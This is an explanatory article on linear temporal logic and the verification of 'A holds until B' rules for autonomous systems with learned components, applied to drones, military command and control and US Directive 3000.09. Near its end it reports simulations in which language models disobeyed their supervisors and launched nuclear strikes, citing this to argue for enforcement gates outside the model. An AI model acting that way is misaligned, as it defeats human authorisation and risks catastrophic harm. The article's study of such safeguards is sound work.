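# Verifying "A holds until B" and other temporal-logic rules for autonomous systems with learned components

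## What "A holds until B" means, and what is usually checked instead

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for rules about what happens over time and in what order. An engineer can use it to state that a drone must hold position until a controller clears it, or that a program must eventually answer every request. Verification proves that a model of the system obeys such a rule in every run the model allows, whereas testing checks only some of them. Engineers have verified chips and conventional software against temporal-logic rules for decades. Systems that contain neural networks are harder to verify, and work on them is more recent. Most methods for these systems check something simpler than the order of events.

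The Israeli computer scientist Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into computing with *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), adopting a logic that philosophers had developed for past and future tenses. This first version had only two operators, "always" and "eventually", and Pnueli kept to two matching kinds of rule: something stays true throughout, or one event is sure to follow another. He mentioned a rule about order (if one user asks for a resource before another does, the second must not get it before the first) but set it aside. By his count, that rule relates four points in time, while "always" needs one and "eventually" needs two.

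The logician Hans Kamp had already introduced the missing operator, "until", in a 1968 dissertation, as Vardi (2008) recounts in *From Church and Prior to PSL*. Pnueli, Dov Gabbay, Saharon Shelah and Jonathan Stavi brought it into the logic of programs in *On the temporal analysis of fairness* (1980) and showed that it makes the language expressively complete. Roughly, this means that LTL can express any condition on a sequence of steps that can be stated using "for every step", "for some step" and "earlier than".

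### States, atoms and traces

A state is a snapshot of the drone and its surroundings at one step, with details such as position, speed and whether the clearance message has arrived. An atom is a basic statement that is true or false in a single state, such as "the drone is holding" or "the drone has clearance". A trace is the sequence of states the system passes through in one run. LTL traces are infinite, which suits programs like operating systems that run without halting. Repeating the last state forever turns a run that stops into an infinite trace.

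Formulas are built from atoms using "not", "and", "next" and "until". The other operators are abbreviations. "Eventually B" is short for "true until B", and "always A" is short for "not eventually not-A". The conditions below follow Katoen's 2019 lecture *Linear Temporal Logic* at RWTH Aachen University. Each example trace lists which of A and B are true at each of five steps, with a dash for neither. The last state then repeats for ever, and the verdict is for the formula at step 0.

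| Operator | True at step i exactly when | A trace that satisfies it | A trace that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| next A (X A) | A is true at step i+1 | –, A, –, –, – | A, –, –, –, – |
| always A (G A) | A is true at every step j ≥ i | A, A, A, A, A | A, A, A, –, A |
| eventually B (F B) | B is true at some step j ≥ i | –, –, –, B, – | A, A, A, A, A |
| A until B (A U B) | B is true at some step j ≥ i, and A is true at every step k with i ≤ k < j | A, A, A, B, – | A, A, –, B, – |
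| A weak until B (A W B) | A U B is true, or A is true at every step j ≥ i | A, A, A, A, A | A, A, –, B, – |
| B releases A (B R A) | A is true at every step j ≥ i, or B is true at some step j ≥ i and A is true at every step k with i ≤ k ≤ j | A, A, A, AB, – | A, A, A, B, – |

Release differs from the weak until only in requiring A to still be true at the step where B first becomes true. If A holds forever and B never becomes true, both are true but the ordinary until is false.

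A and B are atoms here, but either can be a compound formula. "A is true at step k" then means that the trace from step k onwards satisfies A, which allows one "until" to be nested inside another.

The formal until is more permissive than the English word. If B is true at step 0, then A U B is true even if A never holds, so a drone that must hold position until it has clearance need not hold at all if it has clearance at the start. A also doesn't have to stop when B becomes true. "Wait until noon" suggests that the waiting ends at noon, but A U B doesn't restrict what happens after B first becomes true. Philosophers often use a strict version in which B must be true later than the present moment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* explains, but computer scientists usually allow B to be true immediately.

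A system satisfies a formula when all its traces do. Katoen points out that a system can therefore fail a formula without satisfying its negation, because some traces obey the rule and others break it. A drone that fails "hold until cleared" may still obey it on most flights.

### The two halves of an until

On the trace where A holds for ever and B never comes, the weak until is true and the until is false. Nothing else separates them, and this gives the identity

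A U B = (A W B) and (eventually B),

which Kfoury (2018) lists in *Equivalences of LTL Formulas*. From left to right it is immediate: a trace that satisfies A U B satisfies A W B by definition, and B occurs on it. For the other direction, suppose that A W B is true and B occurs somewhere. Either A U B is true already, or A is true at every step. In the latter case A is certainly true at every step before the first B, so A U B is true again.

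A W B rules out a bad event, and "eventually B" requires a good one. The bad event is a step at which A does not hold and B has not yet occurred, such as the drone moving off without clearance. The good event is the clearance itself. Lamport (1980), in *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"*, gives the standard names for these two requirements, safety for "something bad never happens" and liveness for "something good must eventually happen". An until combines a safety requirement with a liveness requirement. Katoen's lecture calls the weak until "conditional safety" and the until "conditional reachability".

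A finite piece of a trace can show that the drone moved too early, but not that clearance will never come, since it might come at the next step. A verifier must therefore either reason about infinite traces or use a bounded until, which requires B to occur within a stated number of steps or length of time.

A second identity removes the weak until altogether:

A W B = B R (A or B).

The right-hand side means that "A or B" stays true up to and including the step at which B first arrives, or for ever if B never arrives. At B's own step, B makes "A or B" true by itself. While B has not yet arrived, A has to be true, and if B never arrives, A has to be true for ever. This is exactly the weak until. Combining the two identities gives A U B = (B R (A or B)) and (eventually B), which worked solutions from Clarkson University also prove by looking at the first step where B is true. Many algorithms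 require "not" to appear only in front of atoms, and release makes this possible because not (A U B) equals (not A) R (not B). Katoen notes that the rewritten formula grows at most in proportion to the original.

A U B can also be read one step at a time, using what Katoen calls the expansion law: A U B is true now if B is true now, or if A is true now and A U B is true at the next step. Weak until obeys the same law. The law alone does not settle whether a trace where A holds forever and B never holds counts as a success, because the obligation can be passed to the next step every time without contradicting the law. Until is the smallest set of traces that fits the law, so it excludes this trace, while weak until is the largest and includes it.

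### The closed loop

An autonomous system produces its traces in a closed loop, in which the controller's actions change its surroundings and those changes affect what it does next. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, divide the loop into three parts. An observation function turns the state of the environment into what the agent perceives. A policy turns the observations so far into an action. A transition relation takes the state and the action and returns the set of possible next states, since wind or another vehicle can change the outcome of the same action.

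Learning can enter at each of these points. A perception network may estimate the drone's position from camera images, a trained controller may choose the action, and a network fitted to flight data may model the drone's dynamics. A bad perception network or controller makes the drone misbehave, but a verifier whose model includes that network can in principle catch the error. An error in the dynamics model is more dangerous because the verifier then checks an inaccurate model, and its proof may not apply to the real drone.

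### Reachability and reach-avoid

Reachability, the most common question about a closed loop, is whether the system can get from its starting states into a given set of states. If the set is bad, such as collisions, no trace should ever enter it, and the rule is "always not collision". If the set is a goal, the rule is usually "eventually goal", which means that every trace must reach it.

A standard way to answer is to compute the reachable set for each step, which is all the states the drone can be in after that step. For continuous systems, this set can't be computed exactly in practice, so the tools compute a larger set that contains it. If the larger set misses the forbidden zone, the drone does too. Such a method is sound, meaning that a "verified" result is always right for the model it was given. It is not complete, because the larger set may touch the forbidden zone when no actual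 trace does, and the method then returns "unknown". Hosseini and colleagues show that for their class of systems no algorithm can decide every LTL rule that lacks a time limit, so a method for such rules cannot be both sound and complete.

A reach-avoid property combines the two questions. The system must get to a goal and stay out of forbidden states on the way. This is already an until:

(not forbidden) U goal.

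In *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) write reach-avoid differently, as the conjunction of "eventually target" and "always safe", both up to a time T. A drone that reaches its target and then drifts into a forbidden zone before T satisfies the until formula but not the conjunction. They also describe a version in terms of sets, where the system has to avoid the bad states only on its way to the target, and this agrees with the until formula. The until formula can be satisfied even if the goal state is itself forbidden. Writing (not forbidden) U (goal and not forbidden) fixes that.

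Conversely, any A U B between two atoms can be written as a reach-avoid problem. The states where A is false are forbidden, the states where B is true are the goal, and reaching the goal counts even if A is false there. For example, "hold until cleared" becomes "reach a cleared state without passing through a state in which the drone is moving". Reachability tools can therefore express a single until of this kind if it starts when the system starts.

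The real step comes when untils are triggered, nested or put in sequence. A triggered until has the form "whenever R happens, A holds from then until B". Vardi's example is

always (request → (request U grant)),

where a request, once made, must stand until someone grants it. Sogokon and colleagues quote a rule of this type from the European Train Control System: after a "train trip" the emergency brake must stay on until the train is at a standstill and the driver has acknowledged the trip. Now picture a train rolling along with its brake off. Whether it is breaking the rule depends on whether a trip occurred earlier and is still unacknowledged, and neither the speed nor the brake position reveals this. No fixed set of forbidden speeds and brake positions will capture the rule. The verifier has to carry along a record of which obligations are open, usually in the form of an automaton, and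 has to keep checking after each one closes, since another trip can start a new one.

Nested and sequenced untils need a record of a different kind, namely which stage the system has reached. Katoen gives a traffic light that must stay red until it turns yellow, and then stay yellow until it turns green:

always (red → next (red U (yellow and next (yellow U green)))).

Here the B of the outer until contains a second until rather than being a single atom, so one state is not enough to tell whether the outer until has succeeded. The same pattern applies to a drone that must hold until cleared and then stay in a corridor until it reaches its target: hold U (cleared and (corridor U target)).

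### Two meanings of robustness

Much of the work on verifying neural networks checks robustness rather than behavior over time. A network is robust if small changes to its input do not change its output in a way that matters. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives a navigation example in which a policy reads distance sensors and scores three actions, forward, left and right. The verifier takes the sensor reading for an obstacle straight ahead, allows every disturbance up to a chosen size, and checks that "forward" never gets the top score. In this example robustness and safety are the same, and the check needs no model of the environment, but it covers only one decision. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can pass such a check at every time step and still end in a violation, because small errors compound over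 a long run.

In signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for real-valued signals with time intervals on its operators, "robustness" has a second, unrelated meaning. It is the margin by which a trace satisfies a rule, and it is negative if the trace breaks the rule. If the rule is to stay at least 5 metres from an obstacle, a flight whose closest approach is 7 metres has a margin of +2, and one that comes within 4 metres has a margin of −1. A controller can be robust to sensor noise, in the network sense, and still steer the drone to a margin of −1.

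### What the field mostly checks

The July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues is a good guide to where the effort has gone. It covers verification after training for policies from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. It groups the properties into safety (such as avoiding collisions), robustness (to noise or deliberate disturbance) and reachability (such as completing a task), with no separate group for the order of events. Its comparison table has columns for robustness, safety and enumeration, which means mapping out all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. Nearly every entry is "step-wise", meaning that it examines one decision at a time. Three entries are multi-step, and only one of them uses temporal logic. That method gives a probabilistic guarantee, and the survey rates it only partly ready for use on trained policies.

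Marzari and colleagues include LTL in their definitions, where a policy violates a formula if some trace of the closed loop, from some allowed starting state, fails to satisfy it. They say little work follows because combining the system with an automaton for the formula can produce a model exponentially larger than the system alone, making formal verification intractable for high-dimensional systems or long horizons.

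The table probably understates the work in this field, because it omits the method of Hosseini and colleagues, which accepts any LTL formula and had appeared the year before. But the earlier closed-loop methods that Hosseini and colleagues review are also limited. Each has at least two of four restrictions: it handles only a single agent, checks only reachability within a time limit, ignores uncertainty in the environment, or requires agents without memory.

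## Why command and control depends on the order of events

Command and control means directing a military force. Commanders give orders, staffs and radio networks pass them on, units carry them out, and commanders sometimes withdraw them. Each order changes what a unit may do from then on. A missile launch that is permitted one second after the authorisation arrives would have been a serious incident one second before it. So most of the rules are about which events must come before others. Here are four typical ones.

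| Rule | What starts it | What must hold | What ends it | If the ending never comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No engagement before authorisation | The mission begins | The drone does not fire | A commander authorises the attack | The drone never fires, which is fine |
| Hold position until relieved | The unit receives the order to hold | The unit stays where it is | Another unit takes over | The unit stays, and someone has to keep supplying it |
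| Loiter until the link returns | The radio link drops | The drone circles | The link returns | The drone runs out of fuel |
| Keep custody of a target until handover | A sensor picks up the target | The sensor tracks it without a gap | Another sensor takes over the track | The sensor can never do anything else |

The last column shows where "until" and "weak until" differ. The authorisation rule is a weak until, because a drone that never gets permission and never fires has obeyed it. For the loitering rule, an ordinary until would require the link to return, which no drone can guarantee while an enemy is jamming it, but a weak until would let the drone circle until it ran out of fuel and crashed. The rule therefore needs another way for the loitering to end, such as flying home when fuel reaches the reserve. The English sentence doesn't specify one, so whoever turns it into a formula has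 to choose.

Withdrawn orders need a rule of their own. Suppose a commander authorises an attack at noon and cancels it at 12:05, and the drone fires at 12:10. The drone has still obeyed "do not fire until authorised", because that rule applies only up to the authorisation. To forbid the shot, the engineer has to add a triggered until: whenever a commander withdraws an authorisation, the drone does not fire from then until it has a new one. Because orders take time to travel, it also matters whether "withdraws" refers to the commander sending the cancellation or the drone receiving it. If the cancellation reaches the drone at 12:07, a shot at 12:06 breaks the rule only in the first case.

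### Two runs through the same states

At each step, a model might record only whether a drone is waiting, receiving an authorisation, or firing. Here are two runs of such a model.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised run | waiting | receiving | waiting | firing | waiting |
| Unauthorised run | waiting | firing | waiting | receiving | waiting |

Both runs visit the same three states and make the same moves between them, from waiting to receiving and back, and from waiting to firing and back. A check of which states the drone can reach therefore gives the same result for both. If the engineer marks "firing" as forbidden, the check rejects both runs, including the one in which the drone followed orders, and otherwise it accepts both.

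Computing a separate reachable set for each step does not fix this. Firing at step 3 is a violation unless the authorisation came at step 1, but the set for step 3 contains "firing" either way. The model's state also does not record whether authorisation was given earlier. The drone is in the same state at step 2 of the authorised run as at step 0, so a model that allows it to fire next after step 2 must also allow it after step 0.

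As with the train's emergency brake, the solution is to add a record to the state, here showing whether an authorisation has arrived. The authorised run then passes through "firing, authorised" and the unauthorised run through "firing, not authorised", so an engineer can mark the second state as forbidden and give the problem to an ordinary reachability tool. Each yes-or-no record can double the number of states. A drone that needs separate permission for each of ten targets needs ten records, which have 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations.

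If the record of a commander's approval is a flag in the drone's own software, a proof can show that the drone never fires while the flag is down without showing that a commander raised it. To prove that a commander did, the verifier also has to model the radio link, including any messages an enemy could forge.

Checking the network's robustness cannot show whether either run followed the authorisation rule. If the network that decides to fire receives only a camera image, that image may show the same truck from the same angle in both runs, and a robustness check around it then gives the same result for both. A network can be perfectly robust and still fire at every truck, with or without permission. If a switch keeps the weapon disabled until permission arrives, the system breaks no authorisation rule, even if small changes to the image easily confuse the network.

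### The rules in Directive 3000.09

Real rules of this kind appear in Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons. The version discussed here is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive of the same title. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum also ordered a yearly review to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. No revised text appears to be public, but one may exist and may have changed the clauses below.

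**Operator selection.** The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. As a temporal rule, this means the weapon does not engage each target until an operator selects that target. Under the glossary, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank, so a single "weapons free" flag would not be enough of a record. The glossary is looser about fire-and-forget missiles, for which it relies on tactics that "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. For these missiles, the rule holds with some probability and is not claimed to hold in every run.

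An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can select and engage targets without further operator input once someone has activated it. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve each target. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) complains that Pentagon officials and world leaders often say it does. The directive also has an ordering rule for the department itself, under which senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

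The Department of Defense's 2012 text required that, if communications failed or degraded, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. This is a triggered "until" rule. Whenever the link drops, the weapon must not engage a new target until the link is back and an operator has chosen one. The rule still allowed the weapon to continue attacking a target chosen before the link dropped, when nobody could call off the attack.

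The 2023 text dropped this clause. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still covers the case in general terms, since a weapon that engages only selected targets should keep doing so without a link. But the definition describes what a weapon "is intended to" do, whereas the old clause required designers to build in a specific response to a specific event. This was a loss for verifiers, because the old clause was much closer to something they could check.

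A weapon must complete an engagement within a time frame and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must terminate the engagement or "obtain additional operator input before continuing". The time limit makes this a bounded until with a fallback. Once the limit has passed, the weapon may not attack again until an operator responds. A verifier needs numbers for the time and area, and only the commander can supply them.

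The 2012 version of this clause used the verb "seek" where the 2023 version uses "obtain". Taken literally, the 2012 wording allowed a drone to request input, receive no answer and carry on, whereas the 2023 wording requires it to wait for an answer. In A U B, B changed from "the drone requests input" to "the operator answers".

The directive's section on testing uses terms close to those of formal verification. It refers to a weapon's "operating states" and to a "state transition matrix", which describes how the system can move from one operating state to another. Changes to the matrix after initial testing may require a new operational test of the whole system. But the two runs above have identical transitions, so the matrix would reveal the unauthorised shot only if the operating state included the authorisation. The Department of Defense's definition of an operating state allows this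 but does not require it. The directive also does not call for proofs or temporal logic. It requires "rigorous" verification and realistic testing, and even these requirements may be weakened. In a June 2026 letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks of a revision that compresses testing and verification or curtails human judgement.

Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons are capable of full autonomy, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. The software of such a weapon does not enforce the order "select, then engage", so a verifier who examined the software alone would correctly find a violation of the selection rule. The rule holds only for the weapon together with operators who follow their procedures.

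### Where AI enters the chain of command

The learned component is often far removed from the firing of a weapon. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the Pentagon's strategy for joint all-domain command and control, which is meant to combine information from every domain of warfare so that commanders can decide faster. The strategy has three parts: sense, make sense, and act. AI is used mainly in "make sense", where it takes in, organises and analyses information before a commander decides. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications with joint all-domain command and control.

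A system like this can fully obey "no engagement before authorisation" while a network influences every authorisation. Engineers could also write ordering rules for the earlier stage, such as "no target goes to a commander until a second sensor has confirmed it". The current directive probably would not cover software at that stage, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which chooses targets and timing is itself a weapon system and that the definition should change to include it.

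A Pentagon memo of November 30, 2026 set October 1, 2027 as the date for initial operations of a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### What formal rules can secure

The strongest argument for formal rules in this field comes from nuclear command, control and communications. In *Formal Methods for NC3*, Wick (2020), a scientist at the verification company Galois, argues that these systems need proof because they are so hard to test. They run less often than commercial systems, and the moment they matter most will be unpredictable and probably chaotic. Wick divides the work into a proof that a communication protocol has the properties its designers want and a proof that the code implements the protocol.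 Together, the proofs show that the code has those properties.

Model-checking tools have handled the protocol proof automatically for decades. Wick's examples are "always eventually" properties, such as that the protocol is always eventually ready to receive data. "A holds until B" includes a similar liveness requirement, that B eventually happens. A crew ordered to hold until cleared depends on a network that will eventually deliver the clearance, and Wick asks whether a system would still respond if its main links failed and it had to fall back on modems over analogue telephone lines. Tools for the code proof are newer. Galois used one to verify key components of Amazon's cloud storage, and the proof runs again whenever the code changes. Rerunning the proof would matter even more for a learned component, because a proof about one version may not hold after retraining.

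Wick notes that such proofs hold only if the model of the hardware is right and nobody has tampered with the software, so Galois also tests these assumptions. Wick also wants designers of nuclear communication systems to supply an executable specification, a precise, machine-readable description of how the protocol should work, because English descriptions are easy to misunderstand. The argument covers only protocols and conventional code, not learned components.

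Verification can still be useful for a system that contains learned components. Engineers can put a small gate, written in conventional code, between the network and the weapon. The gate passes on a command to fire only if it holds a valid authorisation for that target. If the engineers prove the gate correct, and there is no other path to the trigger, the drone cannot fire before the gate has accepted an authorisation, whatever the network outputs. This seems to me an unusually good way to enforce the rule that matters most, because nobody has to analyse the network.

 

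A gate can only block actions, so it can stop a drone from firing but can't make a tracking network keep tracking a target or a trained controller hold its position. The custody and holding rules require the learned component to keep doing something, so checking them means analysing that component together with its surroundings.

### What no formula settles

Sceptics can accept all of this and still reply that the hard questions are about other problems, such as identification. Suppose that an operator selects a truck, the truck passes a bus, and the tracking network confuses the two. The gate holds a valid authorisation for "target 7", and the drone attacks the vehicle that its software now labels target 7. Every atom in the formula has the required value in the software, but the drone has hit the bus. A proof about order depends on its atoms having the correct values, and in a system like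 this a network supplies those values.

"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is no easier to formalize, because it isn't a statement that is true or false in a single state. An operator who approves every recommendation within two seconds satisfies "no engagement until a human approves" just as well as one who studies the images first. Engineers could require a minimum delay, or require the operator to open the images, but a bored operator can satisfy those rules too.

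Fujimoto and Benz raise the problem of trust between states. In arms control, "verification" means that one country checks whether another is keeping an agreement. Their example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Experts on either side can confirm such physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable method for revealing harmful outcomes in advance, and that research on the inner workings of neural networks does not yet yield evidence that all experts would accept.

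A machine-checked proof meets part of this demand, since a rival's experts could run the checker themselves. But they would also need to know that the weapons in the field run the software the proof covers, and few governments would let an adversary inspect that. Wick assumes that nobody has tampered with the software, which a company can test on its own machines but a rival state cannot test on its adversary's weapons.

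Fujimoto and Benz also cite simulations in which language models disobeyed their supervisors and launched nuclear strikes. These simulations support the use of formal rules, at least for authorisation, because if a model may ignore an instruction to wait, something outside the model has to enforce the wait. The sceptics have a stronger case on identification and judgement, where a system can be correctly proved to follow its rules and still make a terrible mistake.

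### The public record

None of the directives, letters and papers discussed above reports checking a learned component in a fielded command system against a temporal rule. That is weak evidence that no one has done so, because the Pentagon discloses very little about its reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the directive's review. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that congressional researchers knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review by 2019, and that an official would not comment in 2023. If such checks exist, outsiders cannot tell which rules they covered or what assumptions about the network they relied on.

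## Turning a rule into a formula

Verifying "the drone holds position until it is cleared" requires first deciding what the sentence means. The English wording leaves several questions open, and each answer gives a different formula. In the traces below, H means the drone is holding, C that a clearance message arrives, O that an order to hold arrives, and X that a cancellation arrives. A dash means none of these, and the last state repeats forever.

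| Reading | Formula | Trace | What the trace separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance may never come | hold W cleared | H, H, C, –, – | Satisfies this, breaks "always hold" |
| Clearance must come | hold U cleared | H, H, H, H, H | Breaks this, satisfies hold W cleared |
| Clearance must come within three steps | hold U[0,3] cleared | H, H, H, H, C | Breaks this, satisfies hold U cleared |
| The drone may leave after three steps without clearance | hold W (cleared or timeout) | H, H, H, H, – | Satisfies this, breaks hold W cleared |
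| The drone is still holding when clearance arrives | cleared R hold | H, H, C, –, – | Breaks this, satisfies hold W cleared |
| Each order starts the rule afresh | always (ordered → (hold W cleared)) | H+O, C, –, O, – | Breaks this, satisfies hold W cleared |
| A cancellation restores the duty to hold | (hold W cleared) and always (cancelled → (hold W cleared)) | H, C, –, X, – | Breaks this, satisfies hold W cleared |
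| The drone may move only while clearance is in force | always (hold or cleared) | H, C, –, –, – | Breaks this, satisfies hold W cleared |

"Timeout" is an atom that becomes true at step 4 and stays true.

### Who controls the clearance

Under "hold U cleared", a run in which the commander never calls violates the rule, and no change to the drone can prevent that. Such a rule is unrealizable, meaning that no system can guarantee satisfying it for every possible behavior of its surroundings. NASA's requirements tool FRET includes a check for unrealizable rules, and *Capture, Analyze, Diagnose* (Katis, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates it.

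One remedy is the weak until. Another is to state an assumption about the commander:

(eventually cleared) → (hold U cleared).

These look interchangeable, but they aren't. A drone that flies off at step 2 and never receives clearance breaks the weak until. It satisfies the formula with the assumption, because the assumption is false on that run and the formula then demands nothing. If the commander in the model can always still send a clearance, the verdict comes out the same either way: whenever the drone leaves early, another run with the same beginning has the clearance arriving later, and that run is a violation. But if the radio in the model can fail for good, a drone that notices the failure may leave and still pass. It is safer to keep the weak until unconditional and attach the assumption only to what the drone should achieve afterwards, for example

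(hold W cleared) and ((eventually cleared) → (eventually target)).

Deadlines raise the same problem. "Clearance must come within three steps" places a requirement on the commander, so an engineer who wants to release the drone after three steps needs the timeout version instead.

### The moment of clearance, and what follows it

The LTL until operator lets the drone start moving in the same step as the clearance arrives. If a step lasts one second, the drone may move up to a second too early. The release operator rules this out. Tools also differ on whether A must still hold when B arrives. Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, require this in their definition of until for signal temporal logic. The same formula can therefore express different rules in different tools.

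Putting "always" in front of the rule to make it permanent is a mistake, because "always (hold W cleared)" has to be true at every step. That includes the step after a clearance, so the drone must begin waiting again at once. The formula reduces to "always (hold or cleared)", the last row of the table. *Obligations and The Past*, from the textbook for the modelling language Forge, uses a traffic light to make the same distinction. "Stopped until green" places no demand on the car after the first green light, whereas "always, not green implies stopped" also applies at every later red light.

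For a drone, the choice depends on what "cleared" stands for. If it is a standing permission that becomes false when cancelled, "always (hold or cleared)" is the right rule. If it is a message that lasts one step, that formula lets the drone move for only one step per message, so the engineer needs a triggered until instead.

The cancellation rule in the table still has two gaps. If a clearance and a cancellation arrive in the same step, the clearance wins, because it ends the new obligation immediately. To make the cancellation win, the engineer can write

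always (cancelled → (hold and next (hold W cleared))).

Both versions also require a drone in flight to stop in the same step that the cancellation arrives. A usable rule allows a grace period, for example "whenever a cancellation arrives, hold W cleared becomes true within three steps".

### One approval, many actions

"No action before approval" becomes

(not act) W approved.

Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, part of a catalogue of ready-made formulas by Matthew Dwyer and colleagues, lists this standard formula under "precedence". The lecture slides *Specification Checking* explain precedence as some cause preceding each effect, but the same cause can precede many effects. On the trace "approved, act, act, act, ...", the approval at step 0 satisfies the weak until, so every later action is allowed.

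If each approval should cover one action, the action itself has to trigger the rule again:

((not act) W approved) and always (act → next ((not act) W approved)).

Now the second "act" in that trace is a violation. However, two approvals given in advance still permit only one action, because the formula does not count them. An engineer can write a longer formula that counts up to a fixed number of approvals, such as three. No LTL formula can express the general rule that actions never outnumber approvals, because checking it requires unlimited memory and the automaton for an LTL formula has finitely many states.

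### Easier parts of the logic

These choices also affect how hard the rule is to check, because some parts of LTL are much easier than the whole.

| Subset | What defines it | What it can express about until | Why it is easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety formulas | Every violation shows up after finitely many steps | Weak until, including the triggered kind, but not that B must come | The verifier looks for a run that reaches a bad state |
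| Co-safe formulas | Every success shows up after finitely many steps | A single until or a sequence of them, but no rule that stays in force for ever | The verifier asks whether every run reaches a goal state |
| LTL on finite traces | Every trace ends | Both untils, and the ordinary one fails if the trace ends before B | Ordinary finite automata are enough |
| Bounded formulas | Every temporal operator has a time limit | Bounded until, including the triggered kind during a mission of fixed length | A fixed number of steps settles the verdict |

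The triggered until with an ordinary until inside, always (R → (A U B)), is not a safety formula, because B must eventually occur and no finite trace can show that it never will. It is not co-safe, because no finite trace can show that the rule will hold for all future triggers. Adding a deadline for B makes it a safety formula, because a finite trace can show that the deadline was missed.

Finite traces suit missions that end, but familiar formulas can mean something different on them. Under the usual definition, which Roy and Huang (2026) adopt in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, "always eventually B" only requires B to hold at the last step. A drone that should keep checking its fuel gauge would satisfy this formula by checking it once, on landing.

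Bounded formulas are easy because the until unrolls. For a limit of two steps,

A U[0,2] B = B or (A and next (B or (A and next B))),

which contains no until. Nested limits add up, so a rule that applies to any order in the first 60 steps and allows 10 steps for each clearance needs traces that run to step 70. Mission-time LTL is a logic of this kind, and *From LTL to MLTL* (2025) describes a tool that translates FRET's output into it.

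### Rules that are true for the wrong reason

A verifier can return "verified" for a rule that never constrained the system. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and it can occur in several ways when a rule uses "until".

B may already be true at step 0, for instance because a bug initializes the clearance flag to "on". Replacing A with "false" and running the verifier again tests for this. "False until B" is true only when B is true at step 0, so if the verifier also passes this formula, A played no part in the first result.

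The rule "whenever a cancellation arrives, hold until cleared" is true of any model in which cancellations never arrive. To detect this, the engineer checks "always not cancelled". If the result is "verified", the rule holds only because its trigger never fires.

The third possibility is that A cannot fail. The model may have no command that moves the drone, or "holding" may be defined as staying within 50 kilometres. If "always hold" is verified, verifying the weak until gives no information about clearance.

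In each test the engineer hopes for a counterexample, such as a run in which the trigger fires. A tool that is sound but not complete may return "unknown", and then the engineer has to find such a run by simulation.

### Twenty-three rules for an uncrewed aircraft

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues turned aviation rules into 23 LTL properties and checked them on a simulated aircraft. A program called the Executive, which had no learned component, made the aircraft's decisions from stored "beliefs" and goals. Most of the properties concern those beliefs and assume the sensors are accurate.

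Seven properties come from Britain's Rules of the Air, a document of about 15,000 words that Sogokon and colleagues consider impractical to formalise in full. Fourteen come from interviews with experts about good airmanship, such as checking the fuel before taxiing. Another restates the rule about staying 500 feet away from others, this time with distances in the model, and the last concerns old fuel readings.

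None of the 23 formulas uses "until", and only one uses "release". The rule against taxiing without permission became "always, if the Executive believes it is taxiing, it believes it has taxi clearance". This works because the second belief serves as a record of the clearance. But the program must delete that belief once the clearance lapses, or the formula would allow taxiing again on an old clearance.

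The fuel property shows that this danger is real. It requires the Executive to eventually delete each fuel reading, and the model checker found a violation in under six minutes. The program took a fuel reading at three points in the mission but deleted it at only two, so it could approve a route based on an outdated fuel level. Flight simulations had missed the bug because the simulated aircraft always had enough fuel. After the repair, a two-hour check found no errors.

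Some of the formulas do not match their sentences. One regulation forbids an aircraft without radio contact from setting off for certain aerodromes when the forecast there is bad. The formula requires such an aircraft to stay at the ramp forever, even if the weather clears. A weak until would have been closer, since it would keep the aircraft at the ramp only until the weather clears or the radio works. The property with release is supposed to make the aircraft pursue its mission until complete, but it begins with "eventually", so an aircraft that drops the mission for an hour and then resumes it also passes.

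The collision rules have a more serious gap. Three regulations became the same formula, "whenever the Executive believes there is an intruder, it eventually switches to emergency avoidance". The formula sets no deadline, so switching after the collision would satisfy it. The restated 500-foot rule, "always not separation unsafe", closes this gap, though Webster and colleagues checked it only for a head-on encounter with one intruder, over a range of sensor distances. They also warn that in a more detailed model an intruder might never approach head-on. The checker would then never examine the avoidance code, and the rule would be vacuous.

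### Patterns and restricted English

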